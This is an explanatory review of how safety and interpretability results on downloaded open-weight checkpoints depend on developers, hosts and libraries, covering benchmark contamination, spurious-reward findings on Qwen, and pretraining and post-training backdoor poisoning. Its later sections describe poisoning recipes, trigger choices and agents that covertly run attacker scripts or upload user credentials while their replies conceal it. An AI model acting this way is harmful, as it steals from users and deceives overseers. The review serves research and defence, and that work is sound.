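# Trust chains for safety research on third-party open-weight models

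## What does a safety result depend on when someone else trained the model?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them as files that anyone can download. A model published this way is called an open-weight model. Researchers download a checkpoint, which is one saved set of the model's weights.

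Much AI safety and interpretability research uses checkpoints that the researchers did not train. Most university groups can't afford to train a comparable model, and a closed model often won't do because the research requires access to the model's internals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Safety is a large part of the motive, since a deceptive model might pass every test of its outputs alone. Researchers need to record and alter the activity inside a model while it runs, which commercial interfaces allow very little of. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined 258 papers that needed access to weights and found that about 27% of them studied model internals. None of the eight model families behind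 those papers had openly available pretraining data.

The researcher can read every weight in the checkpoint but knows little about how the weights were produced, and relies on other people for that information. A trust chain is the series of parties and steps that must all be sound for a claim about a checkpoint to hold.

### How developers make a checkpoint

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects and filters an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Many recent models then go through mid-training, which is more training on data chosen for a purpose, such as code, mathematics or very long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers, including examples of following instructions,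 reasoning and refusing unsafe requests. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning or training on preferences, which makes the model's better-scoring answers more likely.

A base model is the model after pretraining and before anyone trains it to act as an assistant. Developers draw that line in different places. The appendix to *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes the base version of SmolLM3, a small model from the company Hugging Face, as having saved checkpoints that span three documented training stages. A "base" model can therefore include a lot of deliberately chosen data in its training. Some developers publish no base model. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) sorts 23 open-weight models into base versions, instruct versions (the assistants) and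 safeguard versions, which developers fine-tune only for safety work. It lists no base version for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so nobody outside the company can compare the assistants with the models they were trained from.

Other models also write part of the training data. NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for example, learned mathematics and coding in post-training largely from answers that other language models wrote, according to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how openness affects the security of language models. A model can inherit traits from the models it learns from, so a checkpoint's history includes theirs, and many of those histories are not public.

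### What the developer publishes

Zingg and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can release: the weights, the training data, and the pipeline, meaning the code and documentation for filtering data, training and evaluation. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 come with only the weights. Fully open models, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from the non-profit group EleutherAI and the Swiss model Apertus, come with all three.

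The word "fully" slightly overstates how much of the training data is public. Zingg and colleagues include a model in this class if its developer publishes all or a large percentage of the data, and they note that a small fraction of SmolLM3's data and some of Nemotron 3's remain private. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, and the content at those addresses can change later. Even publishing all the data does not let an outsider confirm that it produced the published weights.

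When a developer releases only a model's weights, researchers rely on the developer's description of the training, which tends to be short. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares what ten leading open-weight developers report about technical safeguards in their models. Six of the ten document how they curated training data for safety. This documentation is one to three sentences long for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM's Granite 3.3 has dedicated sections. Developers generally don't report on provenance techniques, which help establish where a checkpoint came from and how its developer made it.

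### One study, link by link

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know why an open-weight assistant refuses dangerous requests. The student downloads the base and instruct checkpoints of the same model, runs a few hundred harmless and harmful requests through both, and records their internal activity. One pattern of activity separates the two kinds of request in the instruct model but is missing from the base model. When the student suppresses this pattern, the assistant stops refusing. The student concludes in a paper that post-training created the model's refusal mechanism.

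That claim relies first on everyone who wrote the web pages, forum posts and code used in pretraining, and on the developers of any models that generated synthetic text. The student doesn't know who these people are.

The result also depends on the developer, who chose and filtered the data, ran the training and wrote the description that goes with the files. The student's conclusion relies heavily on one claim in that description, that the base checkpoint had no assistant training. If the developer had already trained the base model to refuse, and a later stage had only reorganised the mechanism behind refusal, the paper's conclusion could be wrong even if all its measurements were right. Individual engineers at the developer can also change data, code or weights, so the organisation's account of the model is only as reliable as its control over those changes.

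More parties stand between the developer and the student's computer. A hosting site, usually Hugging Face, has to serve the right files under the right name. A volunteer may have converted the files to another format or quantized them, which means lowering their numerical precision so that they fit on a smaller graphics card. A student who downloads a converted copy is studying slightly different numbers from the ones the developer released. Finally, a loading library reads the files, rebuilds the network and gives the student access to its internals.

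*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, took base and instruct checkpoints of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models from Hugging Face and ran them in TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library. TransformerLens itself depends on Hugging Face's Transformers library. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a reproduction study, used models as TransformerLens provides them and relied on it to preserve the weights from Transformers.

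A link in the trust chain can fail without anyone meaning harm. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* set out to follow BLOOM, a multilingual open model, through its training using 40 intermediate checkpoints. Ten of the files were byte-for-byte duplicates under different labels. Nothing showed which training step each belonged to, so the study excluded both members of every pair. The labels were wrong but the files were presumably intact, so a check for damaged downloads would have passed all ten.

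How much of the chain matters depends on what the student claims. The student observed directly that suppressing a pattern in this particular file stops refusals, and that result depends on little beyond a correct library and the student's own code. But the claim that post-training put the pattern there is about the model's history, so the student has to rely on the developer's word.

### Backdoors, poisoning and omissions

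A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only under a condition they choose, called the trigger. For example, a model that normally writes sound code might write insecure code when the prompt contains a rare phrase. Someone who never enters the trigger sees an ordinary model. One way to plant a behaviour is poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the training data. Someone who has the weights can also edit them directly.

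Undisclosed training includes more than backdoors. It is any training that the developer did not report, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. For example, a developer might mix practice exam questions into mid-training and not mention it. A researcher who treats the resulting checkpoint as a plain predictor of web text will draw false conclusions from it. Outsiders have found such training in public base models.

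The underlying problem is much older than language models. In the prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described altering a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a binary file a machine can run. Whenever the altered compiler processed the source of Unix's login program, it produced a login that also accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration that reinserted both whenever the compiler processed its own source. After one round of compiling, Thompson could delete the suspicious lines from the source, and the installed compiler would still put the hole in every login program it built, "with no trace in source anywhere."

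Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A checkpoint, like Thompson's binary, is the output of a process that its user did not run. It is also harder to inspect. An expert can slowly take a binary apart instruction by instruction, but Zingg and colleagues see no clear link of meaning between a model's weights and its behaviour.

### Who might interfere

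Zingg and colleagues describe four adversaries with different degrees of control over the process. They wrote with a model's users in mind, and a researcher's priorities are somewhat different.

An inference-time adversary controls only the inputs to a finished model. For example, a user might talk an assistant out of its safety training, or a vendor might hide instructions on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive item. This adversary barely matters to a researcher checking whether a checkpoint is what it seems, because the attacks don't change the weights. Researchers who study these attacks carry them out themselves.

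An attacker outside the developer's organisation can poison a model in two ways. They can post text where developers are likely to collect it for training, without knowing whether or when that will happen. They can also alter a popular model's weights and pass the copy off as the original, for instance on a site that imitates the real download page. Researchers can defend fairly well against the fake copy by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the original's. This check doesn't detect poisoned text, because the developer's authentic file already contains the damage and its hash matches. A matching hash also doesn't show that a file is safe to open. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious code in the loading scripts of some models on Hugging Face and similar platforms.

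A malicious insider works for an honest organisation and has to get past its code reviews, data audits and pre-release tests. Zingg and colleagues imagine an engineer who adds poisoned examples to the post-training data so that the model writes insecure code more often. The developer's documentation would then be wrong without the developer knowing.

The hardest case for a researcher is a dishonest developer who controls the data, the training and the release, and who wants a model that passes audits while working against its users. The weights, the hashes and the description of how the weights were produced all come from the developer under suspicion. Downloading the weights does at least fix which model is being studied, since the developer cannot replace a copy on someone else's disk.

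These cases can look alike from outside. Zingg and colleagues note that even a researcher who finds a backdoor would struggle to prove that the developer planted it, because a third party might have poisoned the data first. This ambiguity matters less for a study's validity than it would in court, because the result is wrong whoever did it. For the same reason, a list of adversaries doesn't cover every risk. A developer can also undermine a result through carelessness, or by leaving something out of a technical report because it seemed unimportant.

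### How many papers rest on the same models

One bad checkpoint could undermine many papers, because researchers don't spread their work over hundreds of unrelated models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text scientific articles for the names of language models. Some names are ambiguous ("solar" usually refers to the sun), so Dunivin trained classifiers to decide whether such a name meant the model and whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. Another classifier removed statements disclosing that a chatbot had helped with the writing. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier for use agreed with its reference labels on about 89% of test passages, so the shares below are good estimates, not exact counts.

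Dunivin then split the papers by whether they used one family of models or several. Papers with a single family tend to apply a model to some task, and papers with several tend to study the models themselves. The figures for the first half of 2026 are these:

| Open-weight family | Share of single-family papers | Share of multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
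| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Among papers that chose just one open-weight family, half chose Qwen. Among papers that compared families, 64.6% included Qwen, close to the share for OpenAI's GPT models. The Qwen family includes many checkpoints of different sizes and generations, and a fault in one may not be present in the others. But they certainly all come from the same developer, so safety results on any of them depend on that developer's data practices and its statements about the models.

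A count from computational linguistics gives a different ranking. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, extracted the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Of the 22,883 papers that used an open-weight language model, 15,126 used one from Meta and 8,788 used Qwen. Dates probably explain most of the disagreement, since Dong and colleagues pool everything from 2018 to mid-2026, and Dunivin's figures show Llama peaking in 2024 among multi-family papers. Both counts still show use concentrated on models from a handful of companies.

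Both counts cover all papers that use language models, and most of those papers have nothing to do with safety. No one appears to have published a similar count for safety or interpretability research. The closest is *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), which reviews one area of interpretability, the study of what models learn about syntax. It attributes 30% of all results to a single model, Google's BERT from 2018, and 62% to the four most-studied models. BERT is very different from the assistants that worry safety researchers, so these figures are only a hint about research habits. The 258 papers that Miller and colleagues examined can't provide such a count either, because the team chose the eight model families in advance.

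For alignment research there is only a small pilot. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers for good practice, two of them on mechanistic interpretability, but did not record which models the papers used. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. With ten papers and one coder, the true rate of citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

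Poor record-keeping would make the missing count difficult. Dong and colleagues found that 19% of mentions of open-weight models don't give the model's size. If a particular Qwen checkpoint turned out to have a backdoor, some of the papers that relied on it couldn't be identified from their text.

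## What undisclosed training has been found in public base models?

The best-documented undisclosed training in public base models is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data. It can happen by accident, because people post both on public sites that developers copy in bulk.

### Test questions in base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four public base models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. The tests covered 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in general knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics and science.

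Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples followed by a new question. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it often answers and then writes more questions in the same format. Researchers normally cut the output off after the answer. This study let the models keep writing up to a length limit, then compared every question they produced with the benchmark's test set, ignoring the question just asked and the solved examples in the prompt.

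An older kind of test gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it can write the rest, which a model might sometimes do by guessing. The prompt in the continuation test contains no part of the matching question.

The study counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the answer options or any accompanying passage, and the correct answer together. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce both the problem and the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. The study ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

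After solving one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in the test set, in order, with the benchmark's solutions. One of them included the misspelling "examble" from the original. In a run on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions ERNIE wrote matched the test set completely. The model could hardly have done this without training on the test file or a copy of it.

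The table shows the share of the test set that leaked for selected benchmarks, and the average scores on all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
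| MBPP (code) | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The WinoGrande row is not evidence of contamination. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other, even without having trained on it. All four models reproduce about the same amount of the benchmark.

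Elsewhere the strict rule probably undercounts. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% of them together with the HumanEval+ solution. According to the study, finding no matches does not show that the training data were clean.

Marking the leaked items wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, which shows that its lead over the other three models depended on questions it had memorised. The lower figure understates ERNIE's ability, since the model could presumably have solved some of those problems without having seen them. On HumanEval, for example, its score falls from 100% to 3.66%, which would mean that it can barely program.

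This evidence doesn't show whether Baidu or Xiaomi included the test sets on purpose. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models reached similar averages to Xiaomi's with far fewer leaks, so developers can evidently build a strong base model without most of this material.

Test material can also enter in post-training. The same study looked at Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks come with hidden grading tests. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges given. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In normal attempts, its output included rules that the hidden tests check but the task doesn't give on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so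 this is weaker evidence than word-for-word reproduction of a test set.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Contamination may also have produced misleading results across a line of research in 2025. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a checking program normally rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checking program with much worse reward signals.

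One study used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that many groups used for reinforcement learning experiments. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

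The same bad signals barely improved Meta's Llama 3 models or Ai2's OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues then retested two published training methods that need few or no correct labels. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on other model families. Papers that had tested such methods only on Qwen had in effect attributed a property of Qwen to the method.

Shao and colleagues suggested that training with random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B by bringing out a way of working that the model already had. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right far more often than the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without further training.

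Random rewards push each answer's probability up or down regardless of its content, so the pushes should cancel out on average. To explain why they don't, Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a safeguard in the training method. For each token, the method computes the ratio *r* of the token's new probability to its old one. Further rewards no longer push the token's probability up once *r* rises above 1 + ε, and further penalties no longer push it down once *r* falls below 1 − ε.

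*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before clipping applies, and beyond either limit the only remaining updates move it back. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which a probability can't reach. Clipping therefore limits how far that token's probability can fall but not how far it can rise, so training gradually strengthens what the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, though individual runs could still improve or worsen by chance.

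Wu, Zhang and colleagues thought the answers Qwen was already likely to write were memorised. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newly released set.

They then generated random arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. This supports the contamination explanation but doesn't prove it, because the problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are long calculations with awkward decimal answers, and the correct-reward runs needed a graded score instead of the usual right-or-wrong signal.

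Some of the original gain reflected the prompt format. The official chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's, sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argued that papers in this line of research had understated the models' scores before reinforcement learning. They wanted reinforcement learning at least to beat putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

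In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered a rival explanation, that bad rewards work when a model is already capable of the task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measured capability by how often at least one of several attempts is correct. On the Operation section of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete any truncated question. Yet random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On BBH, a reasoning benchmark where they judged both models weak, random rewards lowered both scores.

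*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how training with wrong rewards improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers. During this training, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, layer by layer, to find where this restored the improved answers. They traced the retrieval of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling particular neurons there.

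That is good evidence of a mechanism behind the gains, but the way the study chose its examples partly assumes the conclusion. It counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The same pattern would appear if the model had learned to solve the question, or only to format its answer properly. The study attributes a small gain on LiveMathBench to better formatting and existing ability.

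The most informative experiment used OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the checkpoint at the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same written answers with the same random rewards, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Individual runs varied enormously, and a few reached very high scores, so the averages are safer to rely on than any single run.

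The results differed even though the answers were identical, so something in the first stretch of mid-training had changed how the model responded to later training. According to Mao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues had argued in 2025 that stronger models do better under random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. That would not explain the difference here.

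Memorised answers probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' own results suggest this. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the bad signals changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards also help on problems newly generated by a program. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

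*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects to the contamination account, noting that outsiders have found contamination only in Qwen's evaluation questions and that the paper's own training questions come from collections absent from Alibaba's list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The second point is an example of a trust chain, because it is only as reliable as Alibaba's list. It also doesn't answer the main charge, since a model that has memorised the evaluation questions can improve on them whatever questions it trains on.

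All of these explanations trace the effect to training done before the researchers downloaded the model. Mao and colleagues could say roughly when the change happened because Ai2 had published intermediate checkpoints, while researchers studying Qwen had to infer it from the finished weights. In their revised abstract, Shao and colleagues advise testing such methods on several model families, since random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without any real improvement in ability.

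### What a clean benchmark score can hide

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) deliberately contaminated training data to measure the effect. They started with small base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters (weights). They trained two copies of each model on another 25 billion tokens, but only one copy's data included the GSM8K and MBPP test questions, which appeared five times within the first 2 billion tokens.

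The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, then fell back as training continued on other text. By the end, the two copies scored about the same, so comparing their benchmark results would not have revealed that one had seen the test.

Both copies then went through identical post-training on questions from the benchmarks' official training sets, with no test items included. The gap returned, and the contaminated copy led by more than 2 points in almost every comparison and by as much as 4. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the earlier training had only hidden the leaked information, and that post-training brought it back.

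Supervised fine-tuning raised the contaminated models' advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also raised it on related benchmarks that had not leaked, which suggests that the models had learned something more general from the extra questions. But the related mathematics benchmark, GSMPlus, consists of edited GSM8K questions, so it is not a fully independent test.

These gaps are small, and their error bars exclude variation between training runs. The study also describes its starting checkpoints as clean, although Wu, Zhang and colleagues found memorised benchmarks in the Qwen2.5 family. The comparison is still valid because both models share the same earlier training, so it measures the effect of adding five copies of the test to whatever was already there.

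Suppose a team downloads a base checkpoint with an unremarkable GSM8K score and concludes that the model never saw the test. If fine-tuning with a new method then raises the score, the team would credit the whole gain to the method, even though some of it may come from test answers that were in the developer's data years earlier. Kocyigit and Yildirim could detect the difference only because they had trained an otherwise identical copy without the leak. Searching directly for the leaked text with a continuation test might help, but it is unclear whether the test would find traces this faint.

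### Text about AI

Contamination mostly distorts measures of ability, but other training data can change how a model behaves in situations that alignment researchers care about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models and varying the text about AI in their training data. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training.

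The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor must choose between making it follow the developers' specification and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own values. A language model wrote the scenarios from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety.

Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary data and a second on the same data with most text about AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other, in situations like those in the article questions. They did not cover the textbook questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

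| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, even on questions that the documents did not cover. Bad examples made only a modest difference, and only on questions where the model had been trained on matching documents. The filtering result suggests that ordinary web text about AI already makes base models somewhat more likely to pick the misaligned action.

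The difference persisted after post-training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model has already been trained on many examples of it.

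Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only in mid-training, roughly the last tenth of training, or only in an extra stage that made up the final 1%. Each version received about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a thousandth of its training data. In the base models, late insertion had a larger effect than spreading ten times as much synthetic text throughout training, for both good and bad documents. After post-training, the model trained on good documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them only in the final 1%, so a developer can get most of the benefit by adding them at the end of training. Inserting bad documents late left an increase in misalignment that survived post-training, which did not happen when they were spread throughout training.

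These results come from multiple-choice tests of small models, and a model that picks the aligned option may not act on it in a long task. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition. Still, the differences between conditions are much larger than the few-point changes from rewording the prompt.

An open-weight developer could add a comparable amount of text about AI in mid-training without disclosing it. A researcher who then fine-tunes the checkpoint for safety can measure how much its misalignment changed, but can't tell from that measurement how much of the change comes from the fine-tuning method and how much depends on the model's earlier training data.

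Tice and colleagues found that their post-training made the ordinary model less misaligned but made the model pretrained on text about aligned AIs slightly more misaligned. Two teams could apply the same safety training to these two checkpoints and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works. If they couldn't see the pretraining data, they couldn't explain the disagreement. Someone could exploit this sensitivity deliberately by poisoning the data, but the confusion arises even without such intent.

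Researchers can remove part of this problem by doing more of the training themselves. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) needed a model with a trait instilled in mid-training and a control without it. The researchers rejected Alibaba's official Qwen3-14B assistant because outsiders cannot reproduce its post-training. Instead, they trained both versions from the same base model, using the same total amount of mid-training text and the same 200,000 instruction examples. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the documents added to instill the trait, but the result may still depend on whatever Alibaba put into the base model.

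### Assistant data in "base" models

Comparisons like the doctoral student's need a base model without assistant training, but many base models have had some. Alibaba disclosed that it mixed instruction data into Qwen2's pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. Tice and colleagues also reported giving their base models a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in mid-training, to train them on the test's format.

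One way to look for undisclosed assistant data in a base model's training is to prompt the model with the chat template. The template's special markers rarely occur in ordinary web text, so a model that handles them well was probably trained on conversations in that format. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled Qwen's template well, while the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's.

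Results also differ among Alibaba's Qwen base models, so a finding about one may not hold for another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish in response to chat-formatted prompts, and concludes that its chat format came from post-training. This test can miss instruction training if the developer wrote the instructions and answers as plain text, because the chat template would still be new to the model.

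A base model's refusals of harmful requests are weaker evidence of safety training than they seem. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B, whose public training data predate ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though the post describes many of these refusals as incompetent. A model can evidently learn some refusal from ordinary text. The beginnings of a refusal mechanism may therefore exist before post-training even when the developer has hidden nothing, which matters for the doctoral student's claim that post-training created the mechanism.

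Recent web text makes the line even harder to draw because it is full of conversations copied from chatbots. The researcher Bill Yuchen Lin noticed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B often answers that OpenAI built it. Meta might have trained it on the output of OpenAI's models or collected web pages containing such output, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compares the writing styles of models, notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. As an example relatively free of such output, it used davinci-002, an older OpenAI model whose weights are not public.

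## How can a hidden behaviour get into a released checkpoint?

Someone has to plant a backdoor deliberately, whereas test questions can leak into training data by accident. Almost everything known about how someone could plant one comes from researchers attacking their own models. Their experiments show what is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

### Poisoned pretraining data

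Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pretraining data without access to the developer's systems. The poisoned documents are the main trace of such an attack, and outsiders can search for them only if the developer publishes the data.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by pretraining 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

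The attack did not work with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, they poisoned a Pythia model to switch to German after the trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

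In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced a more harmful backdoor from pretraining to a working agent, a model that issues commands on a computer. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then gave each model clean post-training with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

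They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker having to place it there. The table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command after all post-training.

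| Model size | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models. The more effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, so a filter that looks for imitation chat transcripts would miss them.

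The attack rarely worked immediately after pretraining, because the base models had not yet learned the format in which agents issue commands. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning taught them that format, so a researcher who tested only the base checkpoint would have found very little.

The two studies together do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. In Hu and colleagues' training set, 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount of poison in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study. At that rate, the largest model still produced the command some of the time, but the result was much weaker than 92.7%.

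### Poisoned post-training data

Fewer people can reach the post-training data than the pretraining data. They include the developer's staff, contractors who write example answers, and publishers of instruction datasets that developers reuse. Anyone can also fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data and release the result.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor.

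Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, played the part of a dishonest publisher who fine-tunes Qwen3 models and releases them as agents. Once the system date reached 2026, the agents carried out the user's request and also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and their replies mentioned only the legitimate work. The models needed no special training to leave the upload out of their replies, because each poisoned example was an ordinary conversation with one extra action inserted, and the reply that followed never referred to it.

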